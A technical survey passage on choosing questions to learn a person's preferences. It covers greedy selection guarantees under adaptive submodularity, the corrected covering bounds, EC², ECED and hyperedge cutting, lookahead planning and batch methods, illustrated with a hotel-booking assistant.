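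*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to sets of any size. It always uses the error-free EUS as the score, even when people make mistakes, and allows for the mistakes only when updating the belief. Once the hotel guest has answered "a", EVOI stays at zero, but the error-free EUS is still highest for {a, b}, so qEUBO would repeat that question and could discover a mistake.

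Astudillo and colleagues also prove that the expected gap between the best option and the system's recommendation shrinks to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. The proof covers questions that compare two options from a finite list, under technical conditions that a constant error rate satisfies. It does not cover the continuous ranges of options used in the experiments.

Expected improvement, a popular alternative, has no such guarantee. It scores a set by how much its best option is likely to exceed the highest expected value among the options already shown. If the value of the current best option is known precisely, that option cannot improve on itself, so the rule leaves it out of the next question. The answers then show how new options compare with one another, but never whether any of them beats the current best. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which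 the gap in value between the option the system recommends and the truly best option never shrinks to zero.

The experiments compared the methods on six problems, including car cabins, sushi preferences and computer animations of fire. The answers were simulated, although some of the problems came from real people's choices. When each question offered two options, qEUBO did best on every problem except the car cabins. With four options, it did best on all six. Expected improvement kept up with qEUBO at first and then stalled. A rule that maximizes information about which option is best also did worse than qEUBO. It took 13 to 25 seconds per question, compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO, and relied on a difficult approximation that may have hurt its results.

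### How many options to show

The system learns more from larger sets, but the gains diminish. Astudillo and colleagues found a clear benefit from showing four options instead of two, and a smaller, less consistent one from showing six. In Vendrov and colleagues' film test, the leading methods needed about half as many questions with sets of five as with pairs. When Viappiani and Boutilier's simulated tenants made logit errors, the EUS of the greedy set peaked at eight flats and then slowly declined.

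None of these experiments accounts for the effort of reading a longer list. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) includes this effort in a model in which the user describes what they want and then picks the best of n suggestions. The search cost is proportional to log n, the entropy when all n suggestions are equally likely to be best. Describing preferences also has a cost, proportional to the information gained from the description.

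For example, suppose the options have unrelated values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of two is worth 0.56 on average, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. If searching reduces this value by 0.43 per bit, the net value is 0.13 for two options, 0.17 for four and 0.13 for eight, so the assistant should show four.

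## One question at a time: when greedy choice is provably good

Every measure described so far scores one question at a time. A greedy system asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief and then scores all the questions again. Planning the whole interview in advance would be at least as good, but there are too many plans to compare. A two-question plan has an opening pair and a follow-up pair for each of the two answers, so a catalogue of 1,000 options allows about 10¹⁷ two-question plans and about 10¹⁷⁷ five-question plans. Some theorems limit how far the greedy method can fall behind the best plan if the score has diminishing returns.

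### Diminishing returns, with and without feedback

Suppose first that the system must write its questions down before hearing any answers. A function f that gives a value to each set of questions is submodular if a question adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. For sets A ⊆ B and a question q outside B,

f(A ∪ {q}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {q}) − f(B).

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if a set function f has diminishing returns, starts at zero, and never falls as the set grows, the greedy method finds a set of k items with at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value of the best set of that size. The expected utility of selection also has diminishing returns, but over sets of options rather than sets of questions.

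Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the idea to systems that hear each answer before choosing the next question. Let ψ stand for the questions and answers so far, and Δ(q | ψ) for the expected benefit of asking q next, averaged over the current belief. The function f is adaptive submodular if

Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ consists of ψ and some further questions and answers. The inequality must hold whatever the further answers are, including very unlikely ones.

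The property depends on the belief as well as on f. Suppose a diner likes either every dish on the menu or none, with equal probability, and f counts the dishes served that the diner likes. For either kind of diner, f is submodular because it is a count. But the first dish has an expected benefit of 0.5, and if the diner likes it, the next has a benefit of 1. Golovin and Krause use an example of this form to show that diminishing returns for each possible θ do not guarantee diminishing returns under feedback.

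### The 63% guarantee

If f is adaptive submodular and no question has a negative expected benefit, a greedy policy that asks k questions achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best k-question policy, even if that policy chooses each question based on all previous answers.

At any point in the interview, the system could still ask all k questions that the best policy would ask, which would close the gap between its current value and the best policy's value. By diminishing returns, none of those questions can add more, on average, than the greedy question adds now, so the greedy question closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k greedy questions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap, a fraction that is always below 1/e. If both policies ask five questions, the greedy policy gets at least 67% of the best policy's value. If the greedy policy asks ten questions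 while the best policy asks five, it gets at least 86%.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the system cannot find the best question exactly. If it always picks a question with at least 1/α of the highest benefit, the guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − e^(−1/α). Golovin and Krause also apply this to errors in the prior. If every assumed probability is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the true one, α is at most 1.25/0.8 ≈ 1.56, and the greedy policy is still guaranteed at least 47% of the optimal policy's expected benefit.

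Diminishing returns also save computing time. A question's score from an earlier round is an upper limit on its score now, so the system can sort the questions by their old scores and recompute from the top. It stops as soon as one fresh score beats all the old scores below it. On two sensor-selection problems, this made the greedy method roughly 4 to 40 times faster. The scores also give a bound on future gains, since no policy can add more with k further questions than the sum of the k highest current scores.

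### Counting questions, and a proof that needed repair

Many systems ask questions until they reach a target level of knowledge, instead of asking a fixed number, and aim to use as few questions as possible. Let Q be the value of f at the target, and let η be the smallest possible shortfall, so that any value above Q − η already equals Q. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the greedy policy needs, on average, at most ln(Q/η) + 1 times as many questions as the best policy.

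In 2017 Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause then published a revision in which the factor was squared, and listed the original claim as an open problem. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) removed the square, but its factor grows with the number of questions available, even if most of them are useless. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a bound without that defect:

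average cost of greedy ≤ 4 (1 + ln(Q/η)) × average cost of the best policy.

Their version of the problem is slightly narrower than the original, because f may depend only on the answers already received, but it covers most of the applications. They also bound the average squared cost, which is useful to a designer who wants to avoid occasional very long interviews.

The original claim turned out to be false. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, give a counterexample with four hidden coins, each of which shows heads with probability 0.28. The system wants to see one success. Test A succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 shows heads, test B if coin 3 or 4 does, and test C if coin 1 or 3 does. Each costs 1. A fourth test always succeeds but costs 3.6. The best policy tries A, then B, then the expensive test, at an average cost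 of 2.50. Since A, B and C look equally good at the start, a greedy policy may begin with C. If C fails, A and B have each lost one of their two chances, and the average cost rises to 2.88. (A tiny change in the prices makes C the only greedy choice.)

Here Q and η are both 1, so the original bound and its squared replacement would both imply that the greedy policy is optimal, but its cost is 15% above the optimum. A computer search found a case where its cost is 30% above the optimum, so the constant in front of 1 + ln(Q/η) must be at least 1.3. A constant of 4 is enough. The bound also needs the logarithm, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost below about ln(Q/η) times the optimum.

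### Generalized binary search

The theory applies most clearly when the person answering never makes mistakes. Each answer then rules out every θ inconsistent with it. Generalized binary search picks the question expected to rule out the most prior probability.

Suppose the guest types still possible have total prior probability a + b, where a belongs to types that would say "yes" and b to types that would say "no". A "yes" rules out b and a "no" rules out a, so the expected loss of probability is

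2ab / (a + b).

This ranks questions the same way volume removal does, so an even split scores highest. If eight equally likely guest types differ only in the most they will pay for a room, three price questions that each halve the remaining types are enough to identify the guest's type. Asking about each price in turn, starting from the lowest, takes 4.4 questions on average.

The formula also shows why this score has diminishing returns. It rises with a and b, and further answers can only remove types from either group, so a question's score can never go up. For n equally likely types, Q/η is n − 1, so by the theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues, binary search needs at most 4(1 + ln(n − 1)) times as many questions as the best policy. For the 624 types in the flight-booking task, the factor is about 30. This bound is very loose as a prediction for any one interview, but it grows slowly. A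 thousand times as many types would raise it to about 57.

Unequal priors are harder because the bounds for binary search then depend on the probability of the rarest type. Raising the smallest probabilities to about 1/n² when choosing questions makes the bound depend on n instead.

### Information gain can rise after an answer

Expected information gain (EIG) is not adaptive submodular. Suppose 99% of guests want quiet and 1% want nightlife, and the assistant could find out for certain which one a guest wants by asking to see the guest's diary. This question has an EIG of 0.08 bits, since the assistant already knows the likely result. Now suppose the assistant first asks the guest directly, guests answer correctly 99% of the time, and this guest says "nightlife". The guest is now equally likely to want nightlife or to want quiet and have answered by mistake, so the EIG of asking to see the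 diary rises to 1 bit.

The same happens in the original hotel example. The question "a or b?" has an EIG of 0.36 bits at first. If the guest gives the surprising answer "b", asking it again has an EIG of 0.46 bits.

Surprises like these are rare, so on average the value still falls. Only 2% of guests in the diary example would say "nightlife". If the guest says "quiet", the diary is worth 0.0015 bits, and the average over both answers is 0.02 bits, down from 0.08. But adaptive submodularity requires the value not to rise after any answer, so the 63% guarantee does not apply to EIG under feedback.

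A question's EIG can rise after an earlier answer even when people make no mistakes. Suppose three types have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and a question separates the third type from the other two. Its EIG is 0.08 bits, but rises to 1 bit if an error-free answer to another question rules out the first type. Its binary-search score falls from 0.02 to 0.01, because that score counts prior probability without rescaling it after each answer. When people make no mistakes and every question has two answers, both scores favour the most even split, so a system that maximizes EIG about θ asks the same questions as binary search. The bound on the number of questions therefore applies to that system too, even though EIG lacks the diminishing returns used in the proof.

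### What still holds for information gain

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that EIG has diminishing returns when the system fixes its list of questions in advance and the answers are independent of one another given θ. The total information in the answers is then their joint entropy minus the sum of the entropies due to the person's mistakes. The joint entropy has diminishing returns because knowing more answers can only make the next one easier to predict on average. Subtracting the sum preserves this, because each question adds the same amount to it whatever else is on the list. A printed questionnaire built greedily therefore collects at least 63% of the information in the best printed questionnaire of the same length. This guarantee does not cover comparisons with an interviewer who chooses each question based on earlier answers.

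Assuming that answers are independent given θ excludes some realistic mistakes. Someone who misunderstands the word "quiet" will answer every question about quiet hotels wrongly, so the errors are correlated. A persistent error is one that recurs when the question is repeated. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) identifies problems where the greedy EIG policy comes close to the maximum even with persistent errors. The bound depends on how distinguishable the answers remain after the noise, and the paper gives examples in which the greedy policy selects uninformative questions because the noisy answers are too similar.

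Expected value of information (EVOI) has weaker guarantees than EIG. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that EVOI is not submodular even when the answers are independent given θ. For example, after the hotel guest has said "a", the first contrary answer has no value by itself, but the second does.

### When only the decision matters

The system often needs to know only which group θ belongs to, because everyone in the group should get the same booking. Greedy selection can fail badly when it scores questions by their expected information about the group, which is EIG_z with z as the best decision.

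Suppose the assistant is booking rooms for two friends. Each is either an early riser or a night owl, and all four combinations are equally likely. They should share a room if they keep the same hours and take two rooms otherwise. The assistant can ask either friend about their habits and get a reliable answer. It can also ask, "Would you be happy sharing?", but people answer this correctly only 60% of the time, and errors are independent each time it asks.

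Asking one friend about their habits gives no information about the booking, because the other friend is as likely to match as not. The question about sharing gives 0.03 bits, so the greedy assistant asks that, then asks it again, for a total of 0.06 bits. After two questions it books the right rooms 60% of the time, no better than after one. Asking each friend about their habits would have given the full 1 bit and the right booking every time.

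The greedy assistant keeps asking about sharing because, however often the friends answer that question, a single question about habits still gives no information about the booking. It needs about 59 questions on average to become 99% sure. Planning two questions ahead would solve this example but would take more computing.

Ordinary EIG, which measures information about all of θ, would choose the right questions here, but it can choose badly in other problems. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example equivalent to 100 equally likely types of guest, 99 of whom belong in the same hotel. For each type there is one question, "Are you this type?" Asking about the exceptional type is enough to settle which hotel to book. Binary search gives all 100 questions the same score, so it may ask the useful one last and take about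 50 questions on average. The paper also proves that greedily choosing questions by their information about the group (here, the hotel) can take on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the best policy, where n is the number of types.

### Cutting the edges between groups

Golovin and colleagues designed EC² (equivalence class edge cutting) to score questions only by how well they separate the groups, while keeping diminishing returns. The method draws an edge between every two types in different groups and weights it by the product of their prior probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out either of the two types the edge connects, and the system picks the question expected to cut the most weight. Once no edges remain, all the types still possible belong to one group, and the system can decide.

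For the two friends, let EE, EN, NE and NN be the four combinations, with E for an early riser and N for a night owl. EE and NN call for one room, and EN and NE call for two. Four edges join the two groups, each with weight 1/16. If the first friend turns out to be an early riser, NN and NE are ruled out. Only the edge between EE and EN is left, so the answer has cut 75% of the weight. A question about the second friend cuts the rest. The first question therefore has a positive score, even though its expected information gain about the booking is zero.

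The score is adaptive submodular, and Golovin and colleagues used this to derive a bound of 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the best cost, where p is the smallest prior probability of any type. Their derivation relied on the covering theorem that later proved faulty, and the corrected theorem changes the factor to 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p)). The score is also quick to compute because the system never has to list the edges. Their total weight is half of what remains after subtracting each group's squared probability from 1, which for the friends is (1 − 0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

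To allow for mistakes, Golovin and colleagues replace each type with copies, one for every pattern of wrong answers that a person of that type might give. Each copy's answers are fixed, and all copies of a type belong to the same group. This works even when mistakes are correlated, but it can require a huge number of copies. If a person might get any combination of 20 yes-or-no questions wrong, each type needs 2²⁰ copies, about a million. The method also requires that the complete set of answers identify the group with certainty. They cannot do this if every pattern of mistakes is possible.

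Golovin and colleagues tested a fast approximation of EC² on the problem of finding which economic theory best describes each person's choices between gambles. It usually did better than the standard criteria, including information gain and EVOI, and was quick enough to choose the next question while the participant waited.

### Discounting the noise

A simpler way to handle mistakes is to shrink the edges instead of cutting them. After an answer y, the system multiplies the weight of the edge between θ and θ′ by P(y | θ, q) × P(y | θ′, q), as in Bayes' rule. Like volume removal, this favors questions that people answer at random. If everyone answers by tossing a coin, every edge shrinks to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of its weight, so a worthless question appears to remove 75% of the total weight.

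*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2017) illustrates the flaw with three types whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, where the first two form a group. A coin-flip question scores 0.18, while an error-free question that identifies the first type scores 0.112.

Their own method, ECED (equivalence class edge discounting), compares each answer with the one that the type was most likely to give:

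λ(θ, y) = P(y | θ, q) / max P(y′ | θ, q),

where the maximum runs over the possible answers y′. If y is the most likely answer for θ, then λ = 1 and θ loses nothing. The edge between θ and θ′ shrinks by the fraction 1 − λ(θ, y) λ(θ′, y). For the coin-flip question every λ is 1, so the score is zero.

ECED also subtracts an offset, 1 − max λ², where the maximum is over the types, so that a question scores zero if its answer probabilities are the same for every type. Suppose 90% of guests of every type say that they prefer a clean room to a dirty one. The answer does not help tell the types apart, but if a guest says "dirty", every λ is 1/9, and without the offset every edge would shrink by almost 99%.

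The three approaches rank the questions for the two friends very differently:

| Question | Information about the booking (bits) | Edge weight removed, with simple shrinking | Edge weight removed, with ECED |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the first friend get up? | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Would you be happy sharing? (60% reliable) | 0.03 | 76% | 33% |
| A coin flip | 0 | 75% | 0% |

Simple shrinking narrowly ranks the unreliable question about sharing first, and the information measure also ranks it first. ECED selects the question about the first friend's habits and then the one about the second's, and the two answers settle the booking.

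Chen and colleagues prove a bound for ECED when questions have two answers and the chance of a mistake does not depend on the person's type, as in the constant-error model. The number of questions ECED needs is at most proportional to the number the best policy needs in its longest interview, multiplied by logarithmic terms and by 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the highest error rate of any question. This last factor is 1.6 when ε is 10% and 25 when ε is 40%. The comparison favors ECED, because the best policy must reach a lower final error.

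### An experiment with film preferences

Chen and colleagues tested ECED on a preference task built from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They used the ratings of 943 users to place 1,682 films in a space where similar films lie close together, then divided the films into 20 groups. A simulated user had one favourite film, and the system had to identify that film's group by asking which of two films the user preferred. The user tended to pick the film closer to the favourite, with logit noise.

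Across 1,000 simulated interviews at a moderate noise level, ECED made fewer errors than greedily selecting comparisons by information about the group, information about the favourite film, or EVOI. Simple shrinking did badly, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it was choosing noisy, uninformative comparisons. When answers were almost free of error, ECED identified the right group every time after about 12 comparisons, but it needed many more when answers were noisier. Identifying one of 20 groups takes at least five two-way answers, and identifying one of 1,682 films takes at least 11.

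Under the logit model, some users make mistakes more often than others on the same question, so this test falls outside the theorem's conditions. The result is some evidence that ECED works more widely than the proof covers, although the simulated users followed exactly the response model that the system assumed.

In a second test, the system chose among about 16,000 pairs of gambles to find out which of six theories of risky choice a simulated person followed. ECED and simple shrinking did about equally well, so the flaw that ECED corrects does not always matter. Choosing questions for their information about all of θ did much worse, because it led to questions about details that did not help to tell the six theories apart. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) later used ECED's discounting to choose training examples for neural networks.

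### When several decisions would do

EC² needs groups that do not overlap, but a guest may be happy in more than one hotel. Suppose the North hotel suits types 1 and 2, the South hotel suits types 2 and 3, and the West hotel suits types 1 and 3. Any two types have a hotel in common, so the assistant does not have to tell any pair apart. A method based on pairs would therefore have no edges to cut and would stop before asking anything, even though no hotel suits all three types.

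*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) solves this with hyperedges, which can join more than two types. Its method, hyperedge cutting, joins k types whenever no single decision suits them all, weights each hyperedge by the product of its types' probabilities, and greedily cuts as much weight as possible. In the example, k is 3 and one hyperedge joins all three types. The question "Are you type 1?" cuts it whatever the answer, because the North hotel suits type 1 and the South hotel suits the other two. Finding the exact type using only questions of this kind would take 1.67 questions on average.

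The size k must be large enough that cutting every hyperedge leaves only types that share a suitable decision. Javdani and colleagues prove that it is enough to set k to one more than the smaller of two numbers: the most decisions that suit any one type, and the most distinct kinds of type that any one decision suits. Two types are of the same kind if exactly the same decisions suit both. When no type has more than one suitable decision, k is 2 and the method reduces to EC².

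The score is adaptive submodular for any number of overlapping decisions. Javdani and colleagues bound the cost at k ln(1/p) + 1 times the best cost, but they again used the faulty theorem. The corrected theorem gives 4(1 + k ln(1/p)) times the best cost. A large k also makes the computation slow, because the number of possible hyperedges grows as the number of kinds of type to the power k. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) proves a better bound for the same problem with a different greedy method.

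Javdani and colleagues used hyperedge cutting to choose films for people who want something from some category and don't mind which film they get. The system shows pairs of films and asks which is closer to what the person has in mind, and it stops when all the films that fit the answers lie in one category. They also used the method for a robot hand that locates a button by touch. The robot can stop searching as soon as one pushing movement would work for every position the button might still be in.

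## Planning several questions ahead

A greedy system picks the best next question, but the designer cares about the information gained by the end of the interview or the quality of the final recommendation. The exact problem is therefore to choose a policy for asking questions and evaluate it over the whole interview.

### Total information gain

The total EIG of a policy π that asks T questions is the average drop in entropy over the whole interview:

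total EIG(π) = H(θ) − average of H(θ | q₁, y₁, …, q_T, y_T).

The average covers every interview π could produce, because later questions depend on earlier answers. Rainforth and colleagues define the optimal policy as the one that maximizes this quantity.

The total EIG is the expected sum of the EIGs of the individual questions. Let H_t be the entropy of the belief after t answers. The total drop in entropy, H₀ − H_T, equals (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T). Given the first t − 1 answers, the average of H_{t−1} − H_t is the EIG of question t under the belief those answers produced. The result also holds when the system wants to learn only some quantity z, such as the best booking, as long as it still updates its belief about all of θ.

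Since greedy selection makes each step's gain as large as possible, it might seem bound to maximize the sum. It can fail because the question asked now also determines the beliefs at which the system asks the later ones. The hotel assistant loses information in this way if it has exactly two questions:

| First question | EIG of the first question | Best second question | Average EIG of the second question | Total EIG (bits) |
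|---|---|---|---|---|
| c or d | 0.425 | a or b, whatever the answer | 0.358 | 0.783 |
| a or b | 0.358 | c or d after "a"; a or b again after "b" | 0.502 | 0.860 |

The greedy assistant opens with "c or d?" and ends up with 9% less information than the best policy. Nightlife guests answer that question at random, so it is partly wasted when the guest's type is still unknown. An assistant that opens with "a or b?" can then ask about pools and gyms only if the guest probably wants quiet, and otherwise use its second question to check for a mistake in the first answer.

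With three questions, the greedy policy collects 1.062 bits and the best policy 1.076, a gap of about 1%. By the third question, the greedy assistant has also heard the answer to "a or b?" and can adapt to it. The gap can be much larger in other problems, such as the one with the two friends who might share a room.

### Working backward

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by starting from the last question. Let V_n(P) be the highest total EIG that any policy can achieve with n questions left and current belief P. Then V₀(P) = 0, and

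V_n(P) = max over q of [ EIG(q | P) + Σ P(y | q) V_{n−1}(P_y) ],

where the sum runs over the answers y, and P_y is the belief after answer y. The table above is this calculation for n = 2. Greedy selection keeps the first term and drops the second, so it is exact only for the last question.

With 100 candidate yes/no queries, a three-question interview has 10¹⁴ possible policies. The recursion avoids listing them all by following each query and answer one step at a time, which gives 200 branches per step and 200³, or 8 million, over three steps. The same answers in a different order lead to the same belief, so merging them leaves about 1.4 million branches. Five steps give 320 billion branches before merging, and the system has to update its belief along each one while the person waits.

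### Asking as a decision process

The recursion above counts bits and fixes the number of questions in advance. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Craig Boutilier (2002) counts the value of the final recommendation instead, charges for every question and lets the policy decide when to stop. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden and the system has to act on its belief about it. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. Asking a query q costs c(q) and brings an answer that may be wrong. Recommending an option ends the process. The best value the system can expect from belief P is

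V(P) = max { EU*(P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ P(y | q) V(P_y) ] },

where EU*(P) is the value of the best recommendation available now, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The system keeps asking as long as some question, followed by the best continuation, is worth more than recommending immediately.

One of Boutilier's examples has six risky outcomes arranged in a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the liked ones. Each risky decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chance. The decision that matches the person's liked pair is worth about 0.95, but before any questions are asked, every risky decision has an expected value of about 0.35. A safe decision is worth about 0.75 to everyone.

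Suppose the system asks whether the person likes outcome 6. If the answer is "yes", two pairs remain possible and the best risky decision is worth 0.725, still less than the safe one. If the answer is "no", four pairs remain and the risky decisions are worth even less. Every question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and a greedy system recommends the safe option without asking anything. Yet if the person makes no mistakes, the system can identify the right pair in 2.67 questions on average. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking them subtracts about 0.05 and raises the value of the recommendation by 0.20.

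Boutilier's program solved this problem, with a 3% error rate, by computing an approximate value function in advance. This computation is slow, but it covers every starting belief. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main training run took over three hours on a computer of the time, and choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each training step took almost eight times as long. The approximation was also crude, and the program often looped or asked pointless questions. Boutilier built the ring example to defeat the greedy rule, so it doesn't show how often real problems have this structure.

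### Committing to several questions at once

Planning is easier if the system adapts less to the user's answers. In the extreme case, a printed questionnaire, all the questions are fixed in advance and there is no tree of answers to plan over. In the hotel example, the best fixed pair is "a or b?" and "c or d?", with a total EIG of 0.783 bits. The greedy assistant achieves the same total, because its second question does not depend on the first answer. The best adaptive policy reaches 0.860 bits.

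Asking questions in batches is a compromise in which the system asks several questions, waits for all the answers, updates its belief and chooses the next batch. This suits surveys sent to many people and models that take a long time to retrain. Scoring every question separately and taking the ones with the highest scores tends to pick near-duplicates. If the hotel list contained a second question almost identical to "c or d?", the two would have the highest combined score, 0.425 + 0.425 = 0.850 bits, but together they would provide only 0.651 bits because the second answer largely repeats the first.

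Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the whole batch jointly:

EIG(q₁, …, q_k) = H(y₁, …, y_k) − Σ average of H(y_i | θ).

The first term is the joint entropy of the answers, which depends on the probability of every possible pattern of answers. For the two copies of "c or d?", the patterns cc, cd, dc and dd have probabilities 0.378, 0.122, 0.122 and 0.378, which give a joint entropy of 1.802 bits. Subtracting 0.575 for each question leaves a joint score of 0.651 bits. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the sum of the single scores exceeds the joint score by exactly the overlap between the answers. For "a or b?" and "c or d?" the overlap is zero, so the sum of the single scores equals the joint score.

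A batch of k two-way questions has 2^k answer patterns, so ten questions have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. Kirsch and colleagues build the batch greedily, with the same 63% guarantee as for a printed questionnaire. For each sampled θ, they store the probability of every answer pattern for the questions chosen so far. To add a question, they multiply these probabilities by the probability of each new answer. When there are too many patterns, they use a random sample of 10,000.

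The experiments used image labels rather than preferences. On handwritten digits, choosing ten images at a time by joint score took a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when choosing the ten images with the highest individual scores. Joint scoring did nearly as well as choosing images one at a time. When the collection contained three slightly different copies of every image, choosing by individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while joint scoring was unaffected.

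Ober, Power and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, note that the joint score can still select the same item twice, because a second noisy answer helps to average out the noise. Their score measures how much the predicted answer probabilities vary together. It rules out exact repeats, takes far less time for large batches, and was also more accurate in their test on photographs. It is less clear that repeats should be ruled out when questioning people. The best two-question policy for the hotel repeats "a or b?" after the answer "b", which is useful unless the guest's errors are persistent.

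There is also a geometric reason to plan questions as a group. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, assume that people make no mistakes, so each answer cuts away part of the region of possible weights. They enclose this region in the smallest possible ball and ask a set of questions whose cuts all pass through its centre at right angles to one another. With two weights to learn, one cut may leave half a disc, and the smallest circle around it is as large as before. Two perpendicular cuts leave at most a quarter of the disc, which fits in a circle with a 29% smaller radius. Wei and colleagues prove that the region shrinks by at least a constant factor with each group of questions. In their tests with weighted-sum utilities, however, the method did about as well as an older one that designs each cut separately.

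### Searching part of the tree

Methods between greedy choice and the full recursion examine only some of the possible futures. The term "one-step lookahead" can mislead here, because it usually refers to greedy selection. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) applies greedy selection to market research, where people choose between product descriptions. It approximates the belief and uses integer programming to find a nearly optimal next question quickly, because exact updating would require an impractical enumeration.

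A depth-two search of a question–answer tree tries every question, every answer and every follow-up, then selects the opening question with the best average result. Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017) note in *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* that the full search space can grow factorially, and they develop simpler rules to avoid searching all of it. They checked their conclusions about which rules work best with 101 people, who answered comparison questions used to rank ten mobile phone packages.

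*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It simulates many interviews starting from the current belief, and most of them explore promising questions. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Move down the tree of questions tried so far. At each level, choose the question with the highest value of (average result) + 2√(ln N / n), where n counts the simulations that have used this question and N counts all the simulations so far. The second term favours questions that the search has rarely tried.
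2. On reaching a point with untried questions, add one of them to the tree.
3. Complete the interview with random questions, draw answers from the predicted probabilities, and record how much the variance of the belief falls by the end.
4. Add the result to the record of every question on the path.

After 300 simulations, the system asks the opening question with the best average result, receives the real answer and repeats the process. With eight options there are 28 possible comparisons, so each opening question gets about 11 simulations on average. The simulations run to the end of the interview but cover only a tiny sample of the possible endings.

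Wang and colleagues compared tree search with greedy rules, depth-two search and random questions, using simulated people who answered two to eight comparisons among six to ten options. Tree search left a lower variance than the best greedy rule in 466 of 640 cases, and a lower variance than random questions in 588. It also left less uncertainty than the best greedy rule about which option in each pair the person preferred (408 cases) and about the ranking (414 cases). Depth-two search did no better than greedy choice, and the depth-two version of the best greedy rule was slightly but significantly worse than the original on two of the three measures.

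The comparison does not isolate the benefit of planning, because tree search chose questions to reduce the variance and none of the greedy rules did. The greedy rules chose questions to reduce other kinds of uncertainty or to split the possibilities evenly. Some of tree search's advantage could come from this difference in objective, though it also outperformed the greedy rules on their own measures. All three measures describe how certain the system is, not whether its final ranking is correct.

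Wang and colleagues do not report the computing time per question. They say that updating the belief takes less than a second and that running more than 300 simulations brought no significant improvement. Each simulation needs at least one update, so the wait could reach about five minutes per question if the updates ran one after another. A wait that long would be acceptable for a business decision, but not for most shopping sites.

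### When planning gains little

Planning ahead adds little when there are many good questions to choose from. If people make no mistakes and some two-way query always splits the remaining probability in half, greedy selection gains 1 bit from every question, and no policy can do better. The hotel assistant has only three queries and cannot come close to its limit of 0.531 bits per question, so the order of its questions matters.

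Adapting to the answers is also unnecessary when they do not affect which question is best to ask next. If the belief is Gaussian and the person rates options on a numerical scale with constant noise, each answer moves the centre of the belief but shrinks its spread by an amount known before the person answers. A fixed list of questions can then gather as much information as any adaptive policy, although choosing the best list may still require planning.

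It is less clear whether longer interviews reduce the benefit of planning ahead. The greedy hotel assistant nearly catches up by the third question, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments, tree search's advantage mostly grew between two and eight questions. Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017) found in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems* that careful greedy selection itself helps most when there are many options and few criteria.

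Changing the score used to choose questions can also take less computation than looking further ahead. In Boutilier's ring example, the question about outcome 6 has an EVOI of zero but provides 0.92 bits of information about which pair the person likes. A system that greedily maximizes this information asks that question first and, if the person makes no mistakes, finds the right pair in 2.67 questions on average, the same as the best plan. The system still needs a rule for stopping when further questions are no longer worth asking.

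## Estimating information gain without a closed form

The hotel assistant can calculate EIG exactly because its guests come in only three types. BALD has a nearly exact formula for comparisons when the belief is a Gaussian process. Most other systems have only a few hundred or thousand samples of θ from the current belief, usually drawn by a simulation method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, and have to estimate EIG from them. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many different answers the person could give.

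### An average inside a logarithm

To estimate an average by ordinary Monte Carlo, a program computes the quantity for each sample and takes the mean. This works for half of the EIG formula,

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − average of H(y | θ, q),

because the response model gives H(y | θ, q) for each sampled θ. The other half, H(y | q), contains log₂ P(y | q), and P(y | q) is itself an average over θ. The program has to finish that average before it takes the logarithm. If half the samples give an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −1. Taking the logarithms first and then averaging gives −1.74.

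### When the answers can be listed

A comparison has only two answers, so the program can average the probability of each one separately. With samples θ₁, …, θ_N, the estimate is

p̂(y) = (1/N) Σ P(y | θ_n, q),

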